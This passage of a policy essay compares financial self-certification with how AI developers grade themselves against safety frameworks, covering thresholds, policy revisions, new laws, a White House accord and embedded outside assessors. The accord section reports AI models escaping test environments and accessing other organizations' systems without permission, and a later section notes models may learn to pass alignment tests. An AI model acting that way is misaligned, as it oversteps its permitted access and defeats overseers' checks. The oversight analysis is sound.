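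A clear standard or the power to stop a firm does little good if the checker has false information. Whether Peregrine had its customers' money and whether Madoff made his trades were simple questions of fact, but both deceived examiners for well over a decade. Good evidence may not settle the matter either when the standard is unclear. Judges disagree about whether a contract on the result of a Knicks game is a swap, even though everyone can see who won.

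Some cases don't fit this pattern well. Public inspection of auditors improved audits, although inspectors mostly read files that the audit firms had prepared. Perhaps auditors worked harder because they knew an outsider might read their files. Banks' loan models went wrong even though independent supervisors had approved each one in advance, which suggests that prior approval adds little when the supervisor can't test the claim either. Bitcoin futures fully met only one condition but caused no serious harm, perhaps because the exchanges required so much margin or because the market stayed small.

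Self-certification can also fail when the firm itself bears the loss. JPMorgan's shareholders paid for its trading losses in 2012, but its traders and managers had benefited from a lower risk figure. A firm's exposure to losses protects the public only if someone inside the firm has an incentive to avoid them and can overrule the people who want the product approved.

### The limits of the evidence

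Researchers and journalists pay more attention to scandals than to uneventful years, so the table contains too many failures and makes self-certification look worse than it is. For example, thousands of certified futures contracts share one row, while Peregrine has its own. But if only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, some apparent successes may be undiscovered failures. Peregrine, for example, would have counted as a success for almost 20 years. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

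Proper comparison groups are rare. The best are the Gujarat plants, the German loans that moved to internal models at different times, and the foreign auditors that American inspectors could or couldn't visit. None of these compares self-certification with prior approval of the same product. The futures reform of 2000 could have allowed such a comparison, but the necessary figures are missing.

Hindsight also biases the ratings, because a standard is easier to call unclear after years of litigation over it. With 14 cases and six conditions, several other lists of conditions would probably fit about as well. The cases aren't independent, since the same few agencies supervised most of them.

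Madoff's case is a reason not to assume that a government reviewer would have caught what a private one missed. But it doesn't show that the two are equally good, because we can't observe the frauds that the SEC or an SRO deterred. A supervisor could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. For example, the CFTC could randomly sample newly certified contracts each year, review them as thoroughly as if the exchange had asked for approval, and publish how many it would have refused.

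## How AI developers grade themselves against their own safety frameworks

Nobody randomly samples AI developers' safety judgments and repeats the work behind them. Until January 2026, no US law required developers to have a safety framework. California and the European Union can now punish some false statements about the frameworks, but developers still decide most of what the frameworks contain.

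### From capability threshold to release

A framework starts with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the work people rely on them for, and one for automated research. The lower weapons threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred or so specialists whom the project would otherwise need.

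Anthropic's process then runs as follows:

1. Staff choose and run the tests. Most of those for Claude Mythos 5.1 took place in-house, with some outside testers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.
2. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.
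4. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors.
5. Anthropic publishes a system card with a new model and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on all the models it has released. It can redact the public version but has to disclose each redaction.

Anthropic's policy requires the board and the trust to approve a Risk Report only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. It requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and redactions prevent readers from judging the report themselves, though the trust can also request one. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Peer reviewers in the audit profession had a similar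 job, and they gave Arthur Andersen a clean opinion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Staff send their results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

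Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its staff run "early warning" tests to check whether a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level, the company writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and internal bodies review the case before the model's release. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) names the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council as one of these bodies and asks how the public could verify its work.

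| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the thresholds | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Runs most of the tests | Own staff | Own staff | Own staff |
| Decides whether a model can go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal review bodies |
| Publishes | System cards and Risk Reports | System cards | Model cards and safety reports |
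| Approves changes to the framework | Board, after consulting the trust | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind |

A bank with an internal model, by contrast, needs its supervisor's permission to use it and can't change the capital rules.

### The November 2026 decision on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos has looser ones, so organizations in those fields must apply to use it. Anthropic had treated earlier models as having crossed CB-1 and now had to decide whether this one had crossed CB-2.

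An important part of the evidence came from people who used the model on difficult scientific tasks. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed outside reading of the system card, quotes the main results:

- No team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
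- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.
- The model kept making errors of judgment, such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and overestimating how new a small variation was.

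The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, which is a reason for concern. But the feasibility scores stayed low. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computation but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered. These findings support Anthropic's decision under the wording of CB-2, because a model whose plans would probably fail is not a substitute for a world-leading specialist, even if it saves a team weeks of work.

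Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have reversed it. He thinks Anthropic collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", and that this usually produces good decisions. But he doubts it would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, because each model looks only a little better than the one before.

Anthropic has a reason for not fixing a score in advance. It stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed often. That is a good argument against writing a score into a policy that has to last for years, but a weaker one against announcing a provisional score shortly before each round of testing. Banks know in advance how many back-testing breaches will count against them, and they answer to a supervisor, whereas at Anthropic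 the people who make the case and the people who accept it work for the same company.

Outsiders did little to check this judgment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but its agreement covered AI research and development, not biology. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text. MCNAIR examined the public evidence for the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, which came out in September. It found that most of the case rested on the model's failures in exercises with people, and that Anthropic had used few experts and had not asked a third party to verify the conclusion.

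### A threshold that changed beforehand

Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The earlier wording focused on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording focuses on whether a model could replace the world's leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification that better matched the threat it was worried about.

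The difference mattered for the next Mythos model, Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its card that the model did not cross CB-2, but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the old wording, Anthropic would probably have found it harder to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

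The new threshold may still be the better one. If a shortage of experts is the main barrier to new weapons, Anthropic should measure whether a model can replace them. Anthropic also reported the change openly, in a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026). But a futures exchange can't rewrite a core principle shortly before it certifies a contract.

Crossing CB-2 would also have committed Anthropic to less than one might expect. Under the current policy, it would have to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify which specific threats were most worrying, and share advice about them with policymakers. It had already extended many of those protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model received the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2 either. Anthropic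 recommends much stronger security against theft at this threshold, enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers, but it treats this as a goal for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone.

Anthropic had less to gain from a favorable answer than a German bank did from lowering its default estimates. That makes the judgment somewhat more believable, but it also means that the threshold restrains the company less.

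The threshold for automated AI research is more precise, but it has caused a sharper dispute. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. The two sides may not be measuring the same thing. In July, Anthropic had specified that the threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, so if other factors were slowing progress, AI could make research much faster than it would otherwise be and still not cross the threshold.

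Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a February update that determining that a model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

### The guarantee Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policies contained a stronger promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

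Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that guarantee. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

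Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed the AI research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have one can show that their models are safe, in which case Anthropic must at least match them. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

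Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the revision broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and people valued the original promise because it would be hard to keep. The new version does require Anthropic to disclose more. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning about the overall risk, including when it thinks the risk is high in absolute terms, and set public safety goals, though it describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

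Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate. This is close to Thomas's argument for a regulator with compulsory membership.

### Weaker safeguards if rivals lack them

Anthropic's old guarantee was always conditional. Ayobami found a footnote in version 2.1 of its safety framework that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached or neared a capability threshold without equivalent protection. He thought competing labs should not have that choice.

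OpenAI has a similar clause. Fortune (2025) reported that under the framework's April 2025 update, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk". Before using the clause, the framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

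Google DeepMind's framework lists some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them.

Each of these clauses makes some sense on its own, because holding back a model does little to protect the public if an equally dangerous one is already available. But when several companies have them, one careless release could justify a second company in relaxing its safeguards, and the second company's release could then justify a third. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment is a useful check because it prevents the company from using the clause quietly. Banks also compete, but a bank may not hold less capital because a rival has too little.

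### Kept, missed and rewritten commitments

Developers have kept some promises, missed others and changed a fair number before they became due. Anthropic reviewed its own record in October 2024 and admitted four shortcomings under its first policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities.
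- Its tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. The third is more serious, because a dangerous capability that a test fails to bring out looks the same as one the model doesn't have. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this list, which no outsider forced it to do. But its new policy also relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet, by doubling the interval between tests to six months and removing the fixed safety margin.

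Anthropic has changed other rules at convenient times. In March 2025, it abandoned a commitment to define its next set of tests by the time it needed them. On May 14, 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model, from the threats that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that protection against insiders was unnecessary for the risks in question. It also applied the standard as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it.

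The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it makes compliance a weak test of safety, because a company can comply with every version of its policy and still do much less than it first promised.

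Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to reporting its models' capabilities and limitations. It published the card a few weeks later. Ayobami used the case to argue that the public can't be sure a developer has run its safety tests unless the developer has to publish them.

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and left it to its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and setting stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to AI systems that might cause harm inside the company. But the reviewer concluded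 that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### What outside scores measure

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, is one of several groups that have tried to grade the developers. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and Anthropic scored highest. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept.

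In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the December 2025 edition, eight reviewers considered 35 indicators and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI systems far more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so it isn't a neutral grader, but it publishes the evidence its reviewers use.

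Neither score measures whether a company follows its framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring this by comparing 16 companies' public behavior with the promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

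A low security score could mean poor protection or just secrecy, since the researchers could credit only what they could see. Companies can also raise scores like these by publishing better documents. All three assessments came out before Anthropic dropped its guarantee in February 2026. The equivalent of the German banking study would compare a developer's risk estimates with what its models later did, and nobody can do that yet for harms as rare as a biological attack.

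### What the law adds

Some of these documents now have legal consequences under three laws. The European AI Act is binding, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way for companies to comply with it. All three developers have signed the code's safety chapter.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
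| What developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and similar reports | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk (the EU's AI Office gets the full versions) |
| Punishable false statements | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether it follows its framework | False statements about the matters the law covers | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information |
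| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Known penalties by early December 2026 | None | Not yet in force | None |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking one can be illegal even if nobody is hurt. The state's attorney general enforces the law. But the company writes the framework, and it can make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Proving that the judgment on Mythos 5.2 was false would be very difficult, because no published score separates a right judgment from a wrong one.

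An early dispute centered on the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models rated "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

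Companies can reduce this legal risk by promising less. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a second framework for legal purposes. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers both the California law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its new governance framework shows how its practices meet the law, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further. Keeping legal duties separate from ambitions that may change is reasonable, but it may leave the more demanding promises in the document that is harder to enforce. California's ban on misleading claims about how a company manages catastrophic risk should still cover some of what developers write outside their legal frameworks.

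The law has also broadened the risks that at least one company has to consider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the four risks that the EU code names: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier.

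New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers.

The EU code gives more detail on how a company organizes its decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a developer has to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. At Anthropic, by comparison, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, can propose changes to the policy, interpret it, approve releases under it and receive reports of violations, although complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

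A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe but only $1 million per violation in California. If regulators caught one false statement in three, the rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the expected fine would be $500 million in Europe and about $333,000 in California. A company could earn far more than the California fine by releasing a leading model a week earlier. That fine could rise if one false claim counted as several violations, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine.

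### The FTC's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

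Deception law is fairly well suited to voluntary promises, because the FTC would have to show that a company misled its customers about something that mattered to them, not that a model was dangerous or the framework too weak. The law could cover a false claim to have run tests, but it would be hard to apply to an honest judgment that later turned out to be wrong. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offense. It normally gets an order that forbids the conduct, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Even so, Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

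## Outside auditors for AI developers

The FTC's inquiry covers promises that companies have already made. In the fall of 2026, several developers also agreed to let outsiders check their safety work while it is under way. These agreements begin to provide the checking that voluntary frameworks lacked, but they give nobody the power to punish a false claim.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

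1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

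The clause about hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models got out of test environments.

Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and a board audit committee. But the law requires those audits, the PCAOB sets standards for them, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

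In a Cato Institute post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the document by another name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. He considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

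The accord is a moral commitment, but its text accepts that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering this. Existing law may also apply to some of the promises. If a company told customers that it had an independent auditor when it didn't, the FTC could treat that as deception. Companies that never signed, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, have made no such promise.

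### Deadlines for December and January

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, after a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published a schedule. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

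| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

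Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. This could work well if the auditors help make the standards stricter. But each company sets its own minimum, so it could choose one it already meets.

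Anthropic and OpenAI had used outside evaluators before the White House set any deadlines. The accord accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, so both companies should be able to meet the first deadline easily, and that deadline will be a better test of the other four companies.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test skills such as deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. But a tester who sees only the model can't tell how the company trained it or whether managers ignored a warning.

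Embedded assessors are supposed to fill this gap. They work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training, watch how the company makes decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September 2026 essay that every frontier developer admit such a team, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did.

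The first team came from METR. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR staff this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

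METR relies mainly on donations. It doesn't accept money from AI companies, including Anthropic, and it turns down donations from frontier developers' employees. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't seem to need developers' money. But it depends on developers for "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR needs those models for both its research and its evaluations, and a developer could stop supplying them.

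### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

Two reports METR published on November 5 show what an outsider with this kind of access can contribute. Anthropic had given METR the private version of its August Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than the factor of two that would have crossed its threshold for automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that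 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was probably true, but it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. Only someone with both versions could have discovered the omission. German bank supervisors couldn't make a similar comparison, because they didn't see the interest rates banks charged.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published the review. METR's conclusion about risk gave Anthropic no strong reason to wait, but METR couldn't have delayed the release even if it had.

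Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially for anyone worried about the pace of AI progress, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business.

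METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves, which matters because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

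Financial auditors also keep their working papers confidential, but PCAOB inspectors can read them and judge whether the auditor did a good job. METR has no such inspector.

### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic had named a different embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, a month earlier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, announced that Accenture would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Spread evenly, that would be at least $400 million a year between them, more than the PCAOB's 2026 budget of $362 million.

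Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic both as a supplier and as a customer, and the evidence from bond ratings and Gujarat suggests that such reasons can distort a reviewer's judgment. (Accenture itself began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, though the two had separated before Enron collapsed.)

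Accenture's size is an advantage because it can assign far more people than a nonprofit can, and losing one client would not threaten its survival. It also knows how large companies use AI, which may help it find problems that a research group would miss. Anthropic's openness about the funding problem is welcome too, but the conflict of interest remains.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Among Anthropic's evaluators, METR has the greatest access and the strongest right to publish.

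### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, an AI safety group; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models work internally. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will assess. All four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

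Delaying a report could matter as much as redacting it. A warning about a model is most useful before the model is released, and even a short delay could mean the report comes out too late for that.

Having several assessors makes it harder for OpenAI to influence all of them, and one group may notice what another missed. But if each has a narrow scope, a problem can fall outside all of their scopes. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has invested in one of the assessors, Goodfire, and so partly owns it. In the peer reviews of audit firms, competitors tended to be harsher, so a competitor's involvement doesn't necessarily make a reviewer lenient.

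| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; developers supply free model use | Anthropic | METR's donors for METR; unclear for the others |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic and METR agree on it | Anthropic and Accenture, with details still open | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | Tighter than METR's | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
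| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

No US law requires either developer to continue these arrangements. Ending one after a critical report would look bad, which offers some protection. But a developer could gradually reduce an assessor's access or decline to renew its agreement without attracting much attention.

### Whether embedded assessors can be a real check

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center where some of those people have desks. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a serious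 check is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

He wrote this a month before METR's team arrived at Anthropic. METR's November reports weaken his first complaint, since its staff publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold. But one disagreement doesn't prove that METR would be equally frank about something that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. His point about authority still stands, because Anthropic decides whether METR stays, even though METR can embarrass it.

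Anthropic has compared METR's team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and a bank can't remove them or edit their findings. But most of what they write stays secret, so METR tells the public more. Working on site doesn't guarantee effective oversight in either case. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, but they failed to question the bank's new risk model.

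Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Developers rarely make standardized claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may just have learned to pass it. Making auditors more independent wouldn't solve these problems. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself, because researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on private judgments.

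Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the science of these evaluations and the independence of the evaluators. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in response to METR's new access that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

Cotra's argument applies less to simple facts. An embedded assessor can establish whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, whether it reported an incident, or whether its private estimates match its public ones. Outsiders previously had no good way to check any of these. It is much harder to determine whether a model is safe enough to release, and an assessor's answer is still a judgment, even if the assessor has no stake in the release.

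More access also creates a security risk, because anyone who steals an assessor's files may learn a developer's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it will become a more attractive target as it learns more.

### A stock exchange's proposed standards

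Another proposal would make outside checks a condition of listing on one stock exchange. On December 1, 2026, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small US exchange for companies that commit to long-term policies, announced that it had filed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

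A stock exchange can propose such a rule because it is an SRO under the Securities Exchange Act. It writes the standards that companies must meet to list their shares, and the SEC approves or rejects them through the same process as FINRA's plan for its board. A company that breaks an approved standard can lose its listing. Exchanges have used listing standards to introduce audits before. In early 1933, months before Congress passed the first federal securities law, the New York Stock Exchange announced that companies applying to list would need independently audited accounts.

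An exchange's listing standards bind only the companies listed on it. Developers listed only on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange would not have to comply, nor would privately owned ones. Few companies listed on the Long-Term Stock Exchange in its early years, so the direct effect would probably be small. The summary's wording seems broad enough to cover listed companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

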